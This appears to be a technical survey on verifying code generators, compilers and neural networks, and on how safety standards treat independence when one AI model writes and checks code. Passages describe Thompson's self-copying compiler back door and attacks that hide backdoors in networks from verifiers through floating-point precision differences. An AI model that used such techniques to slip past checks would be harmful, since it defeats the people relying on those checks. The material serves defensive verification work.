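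The researchers then replaced some of the exact input values with ranges and compared the two checkers. The 2025 version of Design Verifier matched the third-party tool on 90% of the tests. In 101 cases, Design Verifier declared a property valid although an execution with an infinite result violated it. Such a mistake is more dangerous than an error message because the engineer receives a proof that leaves out the failing case. If Design Verifier also ignores infinite results when it generates test inputs, a back-to-back test could miss the same cases.

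Design Verifier and the simulator come from the same company, so a common vendor doesn't guarantee that two tools treat every diagram alike.

The formulas are only partly independent. Ishii and colleagues wrote them separately but treated the simulator's output as correct and fitted the formulas to it, so any fault in the simulator would have carried over into them. *Machine-checked executable semantics of Stateflow* (2022) defines a large part of Stateflow in a proof assistant, runs the definition there, and also compares the results with Simulink's. In both cases, agreement shows that the definition describes what Simulink does.

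In *Automatically Finding Bugs in a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain* (2018), Chowdhury, Mohian and colleagues took their rules from the public documentation instead. Their tool, SLforge, built random diagrams that obeyed these rules and ran them in the normal and accelerated modes. In about five months it found eight new bugs that MathWorks confirmed. Six were conflicts with the documentation or ambiguities in it. For example, one block accepted whole numbers although its documentation allowed only floating-point ones.

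Comparing the two modes led to only one confirmed bug, which MathWorks already knew about. Checking Simulink against its documentation exposed more bugs, though most concerned which diagrams Simulink accepts, not wrong numbers in the output. The documentation was also incomplete. When Simulink rejected a type of number that one block officially supported, MathWorks explained that the block "prefers" whole numbers, which was an unpublished rule. *Automated Testing of a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain*, a thesis that builds on this work, reports 21 distinct bugs that MathWorks confirmed.

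Jiang and colleagues used a form of metamorphic testing, which needs no separate definition of the correct output. They took random diagrams of 100 blocks and made a second version of each with some of the blocks grouped. Grouping changes how the generator arranges the C code but not what the code should do. They then generated code from both versions and compared the outputs.

In two weeks, this test revealed 102 differences from 888 starting diagrams, while an ordinary comparison of diagrams with their code revealed 60 from 1,248 in the same time. Many of these differences may have had the same cause, so the 11 distinct bugs that MathWorks confirmed are a better measure. One bug made data disappear at a block that only changes a number's sign, because the block was inside several nested groups. Like other metamorphic tests, this one would miss a misreading of a block that affected both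 diagrams equally.

Testing is easier when a language has a public standard and several competing tools. Verilog, which engineers use to describe computer chips, has both. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) reports 16 bugs in Verilog simulators, 15 of them previously unknown. The researchers judged each bug against the written standard and also checked how at least two other simulators behaved. Some of the faulty simulators produced plausible but wrong results with no warning, so a chip designer who relied on one could have approved a faulty design.

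### A fault that the source code does not contain

A compiler can pass on a fault that nobody can find by reading its source code. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so developers use the existing compiler to compile the next version. Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how this lets a compiled program carry information that is no longer in its source.

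Thompson started with a harmless example. In C, the symbol `\v` stands for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. A C compiler's source can handle it with an instruction that amounts to "when you read `\v`, produce `\v`". That source doesn't contain the number 11. The existing compiled compiler supplies it, because the source of an earlier version contained it.

Suppose that the programmer of the earlier version had typed 12 by mistake and later replaced the number with `\v`. Every new version would inherit the wrong character from the one that compiled it, and no reviewer, human or AI, could find the error in its source.

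Thompson used the same principle for a deliberate fault. He described a compiler with two hidden changes, one that inserted a back door into the Unix login program and one that copied both changes into any new version of the compiler. He could then remove the changes from the source, and each new compiler would still contain them. *Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes him as saying that the same behaviour would be called a compiler "bug" if it were not deliberate.

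Thompson concluded that checking source code can't protect anyone from an untrustworthy tool used to build or run it. In a passage that Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reproduces, he adds that he could have made the same point with any program that handles other programs, or even with a processor's microcode.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a way to detect such a fault with a second compiler. Let A be the compiled compiler under suspicion, s its published source code, and T another compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, an earlier copy of A compiled s to produce A. The test then has three steps:

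1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B. B's instructions differ from A's because T translates code in its own way, but B should behave as s prescribes.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has nothing hidden in it, it also behaves as s prescribes. A and B should then produce the same output from the same source, so C should be identical to A. If A contains something that s doesn't, C will lack it and the two files will differ. With the wrong character, for example, T supplies the correct number 11, so C contains 11 while A contains 12. When the suspect compiler was built by an older compiler with different source code, the first step compiles the older compiler's source instead.

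The test rests on several assumptions:

- T must compile the source correctly and must not contain the same hidden fault as A. It can have other faults, and it can be slow or produce inefficient code.
- The compiler must be deterministic, which means that the same source and settings always give the same output. Even the time of compilation, written into the file, would make two honest copies differ.
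- The tester must have the exact source and settings that produced A.
- The computer and the program that compares the files must not hide a difference.

A match under these conditions proves that A corresponds to its source, but not that the source is right, because an ordinary programming error in s will be in both A and C. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since a missing setting could also cause it. Wheeler supports the method with a formal proof and a demonstration on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

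### Trust the generator or check its output?

Wheeler's method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A conventional code generator can also be deterministic, translating a diagram into the same C code every time if its version and settings are fixed. A team can test that version thoroughly, list the faults it finds, and tell engineers which blocks to avoid. This record remains useful until the version or settings change, and it is the basis for the formal process called tool qualification.

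A deterministic tool's record can still be incomplete. Jiang and colleagues found faults that appeared only when blocks were grouped in a particular way, so a block that works alone may fail inside a larger diagram. Updates also weaken the record. Ishii and colleagues note that almost every release of the official tools fixes bugs that could have produced incorrect results.

An AI model is less dependable, because it may write a different program each time. Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, should remove the variation but often doesn't. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) cites a 120-billion-parameter model that gave identical outputs in about 12.5% of runs under such settings. Smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, were fully consistent.

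Programs can be worded differently and still be correct. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025), a model translated each of several programs into another language ten times, and the translations differed in wording but all passed the tests. Ten successes on one task are still weak evidence about the next run because, if the runs are independent, they are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 26%. By contrast, a deterministic tool that passes a test once will pass it again.

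The provider may also update a model without telling its users. The actuarial paper recommends requesting a specific model version, recording that version and its settings with every output, and repeating the tests after any change. These precautions help a team notice that the tool has changed, but they don't show that the next program it writes will be correct.

Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would be hard to qualify. A conventional code generator applies a written rule to each type of block in a diagram, so engineers can test the rules and work out which diagrams use them. A language model has no such list of rules to test. It might implement a refund policy correctly from one prompt and incorrectly after someone changes a few words. Its record on earlier tasks gives an average error rate, which isn't enough to certify the next refund function.

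The team has to check each program that the model writes. It can do this even though the model's output varies between runs, because saved code doesn't change. The approval applies only to that saved code, so the team has to repeat the checks if it asks the model to write the function again, even from the same prompt.

The team then relies on the checking tools instead of the generator. Many of these tools, including compilers, test runners and proof checkers, can be deterministic, so the team can test them once per version, as it would a conventional generator. It can't rely on an AI reviewer in the same way, because the reviewer's verdict on the same code may change from one run to the next.

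Some projects combine the two kinds of generator. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) describes a workflow that turns written requirements into a Simulink diagram and then into C. If a conventional generator produces the C, its test record is evidence that the code matches the diagram. The team would still have to check the AI-written diagram against the requirements, because back-to-back testing uses the diagram as the correct answer and can't show whether it meets them.

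## How is a learned system checked against something other than its own data?

A team can check a learned system against written requirements, rules about how its output should respond to a changed input, the laws of physics, or an older system it replaces. The team needs a standard outside the system's own data because the expected answers in the usual test of a neural network come from the same collection of examples as the training data.

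A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels people attached to a collection of examples, such as photographs of road signs. The developers keep some examples back as a test set and measure how many of them the network labels correctly.

### A test set from the same collection

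The test set shows whether the network has learned more than the individual training examples. But the same people usually labelled both the training and test sets, so any mistake they made consistently will be in both. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets. A program picked out suspicious labels, and people then checked them.

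Suppose 3.3% of the images in a collection show one kind of sign, which the labellers always mistake for another. Because the wrong labels are false oracles, a network that has learned the labellers' mistake can score 100% on the test set, while one that recognises every sign correctly will score only 96.7%. In the study, correcting the labels didn't change how the models ranked, so label errors may matter less for choosing between networks than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

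The test set also has the same gaps as the training data. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained to read German road signs. One network read 96.45% of the German test images correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even after the researchers removed every type of sign that the German collection lacks. Its error rate was more than three times as high on the Belgian signs and five times as high on the Chinese ones. The German test set could not have revealed this drop in accuracy, though the drop may not matter for a car that never leaves Germany.

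### Where else can the expected answer come from?

Requirements can come from people who know the equipment. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Some of its requirements limit the estimate to an expected range when the sensor readings are in certain ranges. Others concern how the estimate responds to changed readings. Seven tools settled all 62 of the company's checks, proving 45 and refuting 17.

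A requirement must also state which inputs it covers. An engineer can write down the lowest and highest pressure a sensor will be exposed to, but nobody can list every image a car's camera may produce. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that most attempts to define correctness depend on the distribution of inputs the network will receive in operation, and this distribution is very hard to write down for images.

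Metamorphic rules avoid some of this difficulty because they only compare two outputs. For example, a slightly darker image of the same road should not change the steering. If x holds the brightness of every pixel and f(x) is the steering angle, a tester might require

|f(0.95x) − f(x)| ≤ 1°.

The test needs no label, so a labelling error can't distort it. But a network that steers towards the kerb in both images will pass the test. The rule also no longer holds if the tester darkens the image so much that the lane markings disappear.

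Some metamorphic rules follow from logic. One group of networks in the competition estimates how many rows a database query will return. A broader query can't match fewer rows than a narrower one, so the estimate shouldn't fall when the query becomes broader.

A verifier tries to prove that a network obeys a rule for every permitted change to its input, not just a sample of changes. For the sign-reading networks, the rule required the answer to stay the same when each pixel changed by no more than a set amount. The best tool refuted the rule in 36 of the 45 checks, and no tool proved it in any. High accuracy on the test set had not made the networks stable. However, each check started from a German test image, so even a proof would not have covered signs missing from the collection.

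When a network controls or predicts a physical system, its outputs can be checked against the laws of physics. Another group of networks in the competition predicts how to run an electricity grid. The researchers who proposed the task attached formulas to the networks' outputs, including the rule that power flows must balance at each junction. A verifier can then bound how far a prediction breaks the rule. The winning tool settled 68 of the 69 checks, proving 62. But the researchers adjusted the permitted violation depending on whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample, so the results are better evidence about verifiers than about the safety of a grid.

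### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020). The original design looks up the advisory in large tables. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that such tables are optimised solutions to a mathematical decision problem, so they don't depend on human labellers.

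The ACAS Xu tables take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate them in about 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It receives five numbers about the aircraft and scores each advisory, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. For a related system, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that networks performed about as well as the table in simulation.

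The table is an unusually good oracle because a program can compare the network with every entry. But the entries cover only a grid of situations, and the network must also give advice between them. A difference from the table isn't always a fault. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier, a network can sometimes do better than the table because its output changes continuously. And if the decision problem behind the table misrepresents how aircraft move, a network that copies the table perfectly will have the same fault, which a simulation using the same equations of motion won't reveal.

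A network can be checked separately against written requirements, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Researchers wrote ten requirements, each covering a continuous range of inputs. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every check within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved that the requirement holds in 139 checks and fails in 47.

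A refuted requirement doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because the system regularly issues new advice and may recover. Proving all ten requirements wouldn't rule out a collision either, because each concerns a single piece of advice. To find out whether the aircraft can collide, researchers have to combine the networks with equations for the aircraft's movement and follow the results over time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did this and found that the early prototype's neural network compression was unsafe. This finding may not apply to the system that aircraft use.

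*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) avoids approximating the tables by compressing them exactly. A binary decision diagram stores a set of yes-or-no decisions compactly by merging the parts that repeat. The compressed version keeps the exact meaning of the tables, and the researchers can check safety properties on it directly. This isn't possible for tasks such as reading road signs, where no exact table exists.

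### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A verifier calculates limits that the output can't exceed for any input in the range. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons, the units that make up a network:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose the output y must never exceed 1.5. Neurons a and b each give a value between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation puts y between 0 and 2. This range doesn't prove the requirement, but it doesn't refute it either, because a and b can't both be 1 for the same x.

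The verifier can now split the range. When x is between −1 and 0, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. Splitting the problem and bounding each part is called branch and bound.

A large network can require a huge number of splits. The leading tools reduce this number by expressing each neuron's limits as formulas in the inputs, which preserves some of the relationship between a and b. Other tools give the problem to a general optimisation program and treat each neuron's on or off state as a yes-or-no choice. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used this approach to verify a network with more than 100,000 neurons.

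A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true property.

### Proved for real numbers, false on the machine

These calculations usually treat weights and inputs as real numbers with unlimited precision. Most computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 10¹⁶ are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ therefore gives 10¹⁶ again, and

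(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0.

A computer that evaluates (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gets the correct answer, 1, but it can get a wrong answer if it adds the same numbers in a different order. Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware and software.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can break a supposed proof. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and checked them with a verifier called MIPVerify. The property was that no small change to a given image would change the network's answer. They then looked for counterexamples in three steps:

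1. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier only just declared the network's answer stable.
2. They found a permitted change to that image that left the correct label barely ahead of another.
3. They made tiny random changes, of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until rounding errors put the wrong label ahead.

Jia and Rinard found counterexamples for all five ways of running the network that they tried. Such borderline images are probably rare in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for them in the same way.

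The verifier's arithmetic can also be wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in the optimisation program inside some verifiers. The attacker builds a network with a hidden backdoor that the verifier misses. Szász and colleagues ran the attack on eight verifier set-ups, and it succeeded against three.

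Their own attack exploits the difference between the verifier's arithmetic and that of the computer running the network. They added a neuron that calculates

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

The same calculation can give 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, a 32-bit format. A verifier that works in double precision can therefore prove that a network behaves well even though the network gives wrong answers in single precision. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. Another version of the network was sensitive to the order in which numbers were added. On one graphics processor, it was almost always wrong when it processed images one at a time but worked normally when it processed ten at once.

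All ten verifier set-ups that Szász and colleagues tested missed the precision backdoor. All ten also missed the hardest of the backdoors based on the order of addition, though none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered that one. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such backdoors, so they matter most to a team that accepts a network from a supplier it doesn't trust.

Szász and colleagues also proved that interval calculations contain the machine's result if they follow its exact order, precision and rounding. A team can use this result by fixing the hardware, software and settings the network runs on, but many environments change the order of addition from run to run. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that use low-precision whole numbers, which avoid floating-point errors. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, claim that it accounts for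 floating-point errors on ordinary processors, but Szász and colleagues did not test it.

### What does a network file mean?

A verifier needs an exact description of the machine's arithmetic to follow it exactly. Most verifiers read networks from ONNX files, which list a network's operations and weights so that developers can move it between tools. ONNX has no formal semantics, so it doesn't define the exact result of every operation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) gives the example of a result that is too large for its number type. An ONNX file records the type, but the standard doesn't define what the operation should do in that case. As with the Simulink blocks, one tool could return the largest possible value while another wraps round to a negative number.

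In 2024, a working group began defining the exact meaning of a part of ONNX for safety-related use. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that the group has not yet announced a release date. Their paper gives a precise meaning to VNN-LIB, the language in which researchers write requirements for verifiers. In the first version, different tools accepted incompatible forms of the language, and researchers couldn't specify whether the numbers in a requirement were real or floating-point. The new version requires explicit number types.

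Roy and colleagues address the missing ONNX semantics by listing what a file format must define, including number types, arithmetic and the function that each network computes. The meaning of a requirement then follows from those definitions. They used a proof assistant to check that the new standard is consistent, but someone still has to write the definitions for ONNX. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) instead translates a subset of ONNX into its own representation. Its tools can then work from one description, but the software that eventually runs the network may interpret the file differently.

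In the competition, the program ONNX Runtime takes the place of the missing definition. A tool that reports a property as false must supply an input that violates it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Previous competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to be exactly within the range. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that supplied the input still gets its points, but the result can't count against a tool that reported a proof.

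The stricter rules make refutations more reliable, but they don't check proofs. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that ONNX Runtime itself uses limited precision, so its output can differ from the exact real-number result.

### How far do verifiers reach?

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the checks (3,164 of 3,373) in the main part of the 2026 competition. The table shows how much its results varied between tasks.

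| Task | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs, network with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cases from networks trained to be stable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Road signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

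A success rate can be high because the requirement being checked is narrow. In the moving-camera task, a typical check covers a shift of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Some checks on the network with 138 million weights, which is large for this field, allow only one pixel to change.

The organisers usually don't know the correct answer to a check, so they rely on other tools to find counterexamples to a false proof. If no tool finds one, the false proof can go undetected. On a task with small vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks, although the organisers had penalised it ten times on other tasks. The task's designers had removed the cases for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound tools. The score therefore can't establish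 whether ACT proved more properties than the other tools or reported false proofs.

Verifiers can also share tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, calculates bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN. The competition therefore benefits from including some problems with known answers, which can expose a false proof even when the verifiers agree. One set has 100 logic puzzles converted into networks, half with a solution and half without. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on these puzzles, and α,β-CROWN received none.

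These tests are especially useful for Vibecheck, which came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Bak also co-wrote the competition report. Vibecheck solved all 100 puzzles and had no penalties in the main part of the competition. The puzzles' answers came from logic, and ONNX Runtime checked Vibecheck's counterexamples, so this evidence doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Its proofs on other tasks are less certain, because the competition would reveal a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample. The organisers want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

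## What do standards require of an independent checker and its tools?

Standards for critical software require someone other than the developer to check it, with more separation where a failure could do more harm. They also classify tools by the harm a faulty tool could do. But most of these rules define separation in terms of people and organisations, so a project can comply with many of them even if the same AI model writes and checks the code.

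### Four integrity levels and five kinds of checker

IEEE 1012 is a general engineering standard for verification and validation. The engineers' association IEEE released the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It covers systems, software and hardware, and its requirements depend on an integrity level, a rating of how much is at stake. Its listed keywords include artificial intelligence and machine learning (IEEE, 2025).

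The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2005) defines independence in detail. The highest of its four integrity levels covers software whose failure could kill people, end a mission or cause serious social or financial loss. Newer editions have replaced it, but parts of the nuclear industry still use it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorses the 2004 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, for safety systems in nuclear power plants. That guide dates from July 2013, and the Commission lists a December 2023 review of it but no later version.

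The scope of the 2004 edition, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, doesn't assign the checking to any particular organisation. The edition defines independence in a non-binding annex. According to the annex, regulations and other standards generally require full independence at the highest integrity level. A project therefore has to consult its own industry's rules to find out whether it needs an independent checker.

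The annex describes five common arrangements and rates each on the three kinds of independence:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, usually another supplier | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
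| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not work on the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the developers' reviews and check that they follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

In the integrated arrangement, the project gives up some technical independence for quick feedback. Using a reviewing agent that comments on each change while the generator is still working involves a similar trade-off, because the agent is likely to read the generator's explanations.

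The annex also explains that internal checkers may miss an error because they share the assumptions or development environment that hid it from the developers. The same thing happens when an AI model reviews work from another of its own sessions. The annex presents this as a weakness of checkers who work for the developer, and it gives a separate supplier the top rating for technical independence. But two suppliers can now get their assumptions from the same model.

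### Which tools may the checker share?

Like the National Academies, IEEE says in the 2004 edition of its standard that checkers should have their own tools and should test any compiler or costly simulator they share with the developer. It exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use and considers it more important to check the data that goes into them. Long use removes many faults, but Yang and colleagues used Csmith to find mistranslations in every compiler they tested, including GCC. The exemption would be even riskier for an AI model, because each new version is a new tool with little history of its own, even if the product name has been familiar for years.

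Another annex of the 2004 edition suggests comparing reused software with a separately written prototype. It warns that an error in the prototype could mask a similar error in the software, but adds that two independent sources are unlikely to produce similar errors. Knight and Leveson had tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment, in which one student's program failed on every input that made a particular program from another university fail.

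The same annex suggests comparing reused software with an earlier system, and warns that this can miss errors the two share. Bun's developers had this problem when Claude copied a wrong array position from the Zig version into the Rust one.

### How NASA decides what to check

NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* reproduces the requirements for independent checking in the agency's software assurance standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B. The requirements use the same three kinds of independence, but the definition of technical independence mentions only people. Checkers must have had no part in developing the system and must reach their own understanding of the problem. A checker who relies on the same AI model as the developer could meet this definition.

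The omission is a little surprising, because NASA credits new tools, as well as new methods and perspectives, with revealing problems in large systems. Checkers found some problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station only well into operations.

NASA's checkers don't examine everything, because a development team can be orders of magnitude larger than the team that checks its work. They start by ranking the software's behaviours by how much each could affect safety or the mission and how likely it is to contain hidden faults. They then negotiate a plan with the project, setting out what they will examine, how thoroughly, and which requirements they will leave out. NASA's safety authority for the project has to agree to the plan, and the checkers revise it as they learn more.

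When independent checkers examine part of a system, NASA tells them to ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it shouldn't, and how it will respond to adverse conditions. They must also relate their findings to the needs of whoever ordered the system, which helps catch a program that meets a faulty specification.

If AI lets developers write more code while the checking team stays the same size, this ranking will exclude more of the code from independent checks. If the team uses the generator's model to do the ranking, the model may rank a function as low-risk after misinterpreting the requirement it implements, and no independent checker would then examine that function.

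Sometimes the developer hires the company that checks its work. NASA can appoint a surveillance team to watch such an arrangement. The team attends meetings, reads the checkers' plan and reports, and tells NASA if findings don't reach the people who need them. It normally does no technical analysis, although it may examine the software if it sees a systematic problem with the checkers' work. The team is therefore well placed to notice pressure on the checkers, but it would probably not notice a blind spot they share with the developer.

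### Aircraft, cars and industrial equipment

Other industries also tie independence to risk. The US aviation body RTCA published DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, in 2011. The standard rates software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Sion and April note that the amount of verification and its independence depend on this level. A project must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, and more of these objectives require independence at the higher levels.

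DO-178C defines independent verification as a check by someone other than the item's developer. For example, the person who writes code from a detailed requirement should not also write the tests for that requirement. Two colleagues on the same team can meet this definition.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, and IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, can require more separation between developer and checker. Under ISO 26262, some reviews need only a different person, while others need someone from a different team. The overall safety assessment of the most critical functions needs someone from another department or organisation, with management, resources and release authority independent of the developers'. IEC 61508 allows an independent person to assess a system at the lowest of its four safety levels but requires an independent organisation at the highest.

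DO-178C's definition of independence allows a project to use a tool to achieve the equivalent of a check by a second person. A project that relies on the tool's result without verifying it must first qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool can be trusted for that purpose. LDRA, which sells testing tools, also describes tools as a way to automate some of the verification that DO-178C requires.

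This permission is reasonable for a conventional tool. A program that measures which lines of code the tests have run gives the same result whoever wrote the code, and the result doesn't depend on an interpretation of what the code should do. An AI reviewer's result does, and the reviewer may share assumptions with the AI that wrote the code, as two engineers might if they had learned from the same textbooks. The rule on separate people doesn't prevent the engineers from sharing assumptions either, but at least they read the requirement separately.

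### Putting an error in or failing to find one

All three industries classify a tool by what its mistakes could do. A compiler can put an error into a product, while a code-checking tool can usually only miss an error already there.

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, defines five qualification levels for tools, with level 1 the strictest. At software level A, a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software needs level 1. A tool that only automates a check needs level 5, or level 4 if the project uses its result to justify skipping other work, such as dropping some tests because of a proof tool's results.

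Level 1 calls for development nearly as rigorous as that of the aircraft software itself. For level 5, the user mainly has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so where the team uses it. The strictest levels also require independence in checking the tool. For example, EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body that publishes DO-330 as ED-215, says that at levels 1 and 2 the tool's developer should not write the cases for testing the tool in its working environment. This requirement doesn't apply to tools that only check code, because they fall into levels 4 and 5.

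The lighter treatment of checking tools makes sense, because a checker's miss does harm only if the software contains an error. With a conventional tool, the two mistakes will rarely coincide. But if the checker tends to miss the errors that the generator tends to make, as in the refund example, they will coincide far more often than one would expect from the separate error rates. The tool levels are the same in both cases.

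IEC 61508 similarly separates tools that can contribute to the final program (class T3) from tools that can miss a fault but not introduce one (class T2). For both classes, someone has to assess how heavily the project relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. Possible remedies include checking the tool's output and using a different kind of tool for the same job.

ISO 26262 puts tools that could insert an error in the same category as tools that could miss one. It then requires an estimate of how likely the project is to prevent or detect the tool's mistake. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification, however badly it could fail. The less likely detection is, the more evidence the team needs about the tool itself.

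### One AI model, used twice

An AI model's classification depends on its use, so the same model can fall into one class when a team uses it to write safety-critical code and another when the team uses it to write and run the tests.

| Standard | The model writes the code | The model writes and runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330, software level A | Tool level 1 | Tool level 5, or level 4 if the team skips other checks because of the result |
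| IEC 61508 | Class T3 | Class T2 |
| ISO 26262 | Depends on how likely the team is to catch a faulty program | Depends on how likely the team is to catch a wrong or missing test |

A current language model would be hard to qualify at level 1 because it has no fixed rules to test and may write a different program each time. But DO-178C requires qualification only if the team relies on a tool's output without verifying it in the usual way. The team can therefore let an unqualified model write level A code, as long as the team then carries out every check the standard requires for human-written code. The model can also write tests if somebody verifies the tests and their results.

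In practice, the standards allow a team to use an AI model if the team treats the model's work as unverified and relies on the checks for all assurance. This works well as long as the checks don't depend on the same model.

If the same model writes the code and the tests, a team working under ISO 26262 needs evidence for the claim that thorough tests would almost certainly detect a mistake in the code. The tests may contain the same misreading as the code, as they did for the refund function. A team could easily overlook this and conclude, without that evidence, that the model needs no qualification for writing code.

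The rule about separate people has the same weakness. Suppose one engineer asks the model for the refund function, and a colleague gives the same model the policy and asks for tests. This involves two people, as DO-178C requires. If the colleague uses the policy to work out the right answer for a few claims, the project gets a second human reading of it. If the colleague accepts the tests without doing so, both readings come from the model, and the colleague has added little beyond approval.

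### AI inside the product and AI that builds it

Much of the recent work on standards for AI covers products that contain a learned component, rather than code written by AI. For example, a neural network that recognizes road signs runs while the car is moving, so its errors can directly affect the passengers. When a model is used to write the car's braking software, the car runs the resulting code and not the model. That code is ordinary software, which engineers can read, test and sometimes prove correct.

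ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI systems inside road vehicles, including their training data, safety requirements and monitoring after release. It has a chapter on tools, but that chapter is about the software that engineers use to build and train an AI system.

In aviation, SAE and EUROCAE have worked on ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and approving aircraft products that contain machine learning. In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, published a proposal on how to show that AI in aviation is trustworthy. Both mainly cover AI that performs a task in operation.

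ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers both AI that carries out a safety function and AI that engineers use only during development, and it treats the two separately. It also covers whether existing safety standards can be applied to the technology, or whether extra measures would have to make up for properties that those standards can't establish. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have started on a successor, TS 22440.

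A team that uses a coding agent to write conventional safety software will therefore find most of its obligations in the older rules on verification and tools, which experts wrote with compilers and test programs in mind.

### Two companies, one model

Ghanem argues that organisational separation no longer implies that the developer and checker will make different errors, since two separate companies can license the same model. Standards require separate staff, management and funding because these are easy to inspect, but the project needs a checker that catches errors the developer misses. Organisational separation was a useful proxy for this when people did the work.

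The point also applies to companies that build different products on one underlying model, or use models trained on the same public code. Ghanem cites a study by Tihanyi and colleagues, who analysed about 331,000 C programs generated by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs contained a vulnerability, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same kinds of mistake.

That study only partly supports the argument. Two models that both tend to omit checks on input size share a weakness, but they may omit the checks in different programs. The study also tested only how models write code, and a model may detect a mistake in review that it makes when writing. Nogueira and colleagues' results are more relevant, since most of the overlap in failures remained when the programs came from different models. However, they too tested only code generation, not how well one model checks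 another's code.

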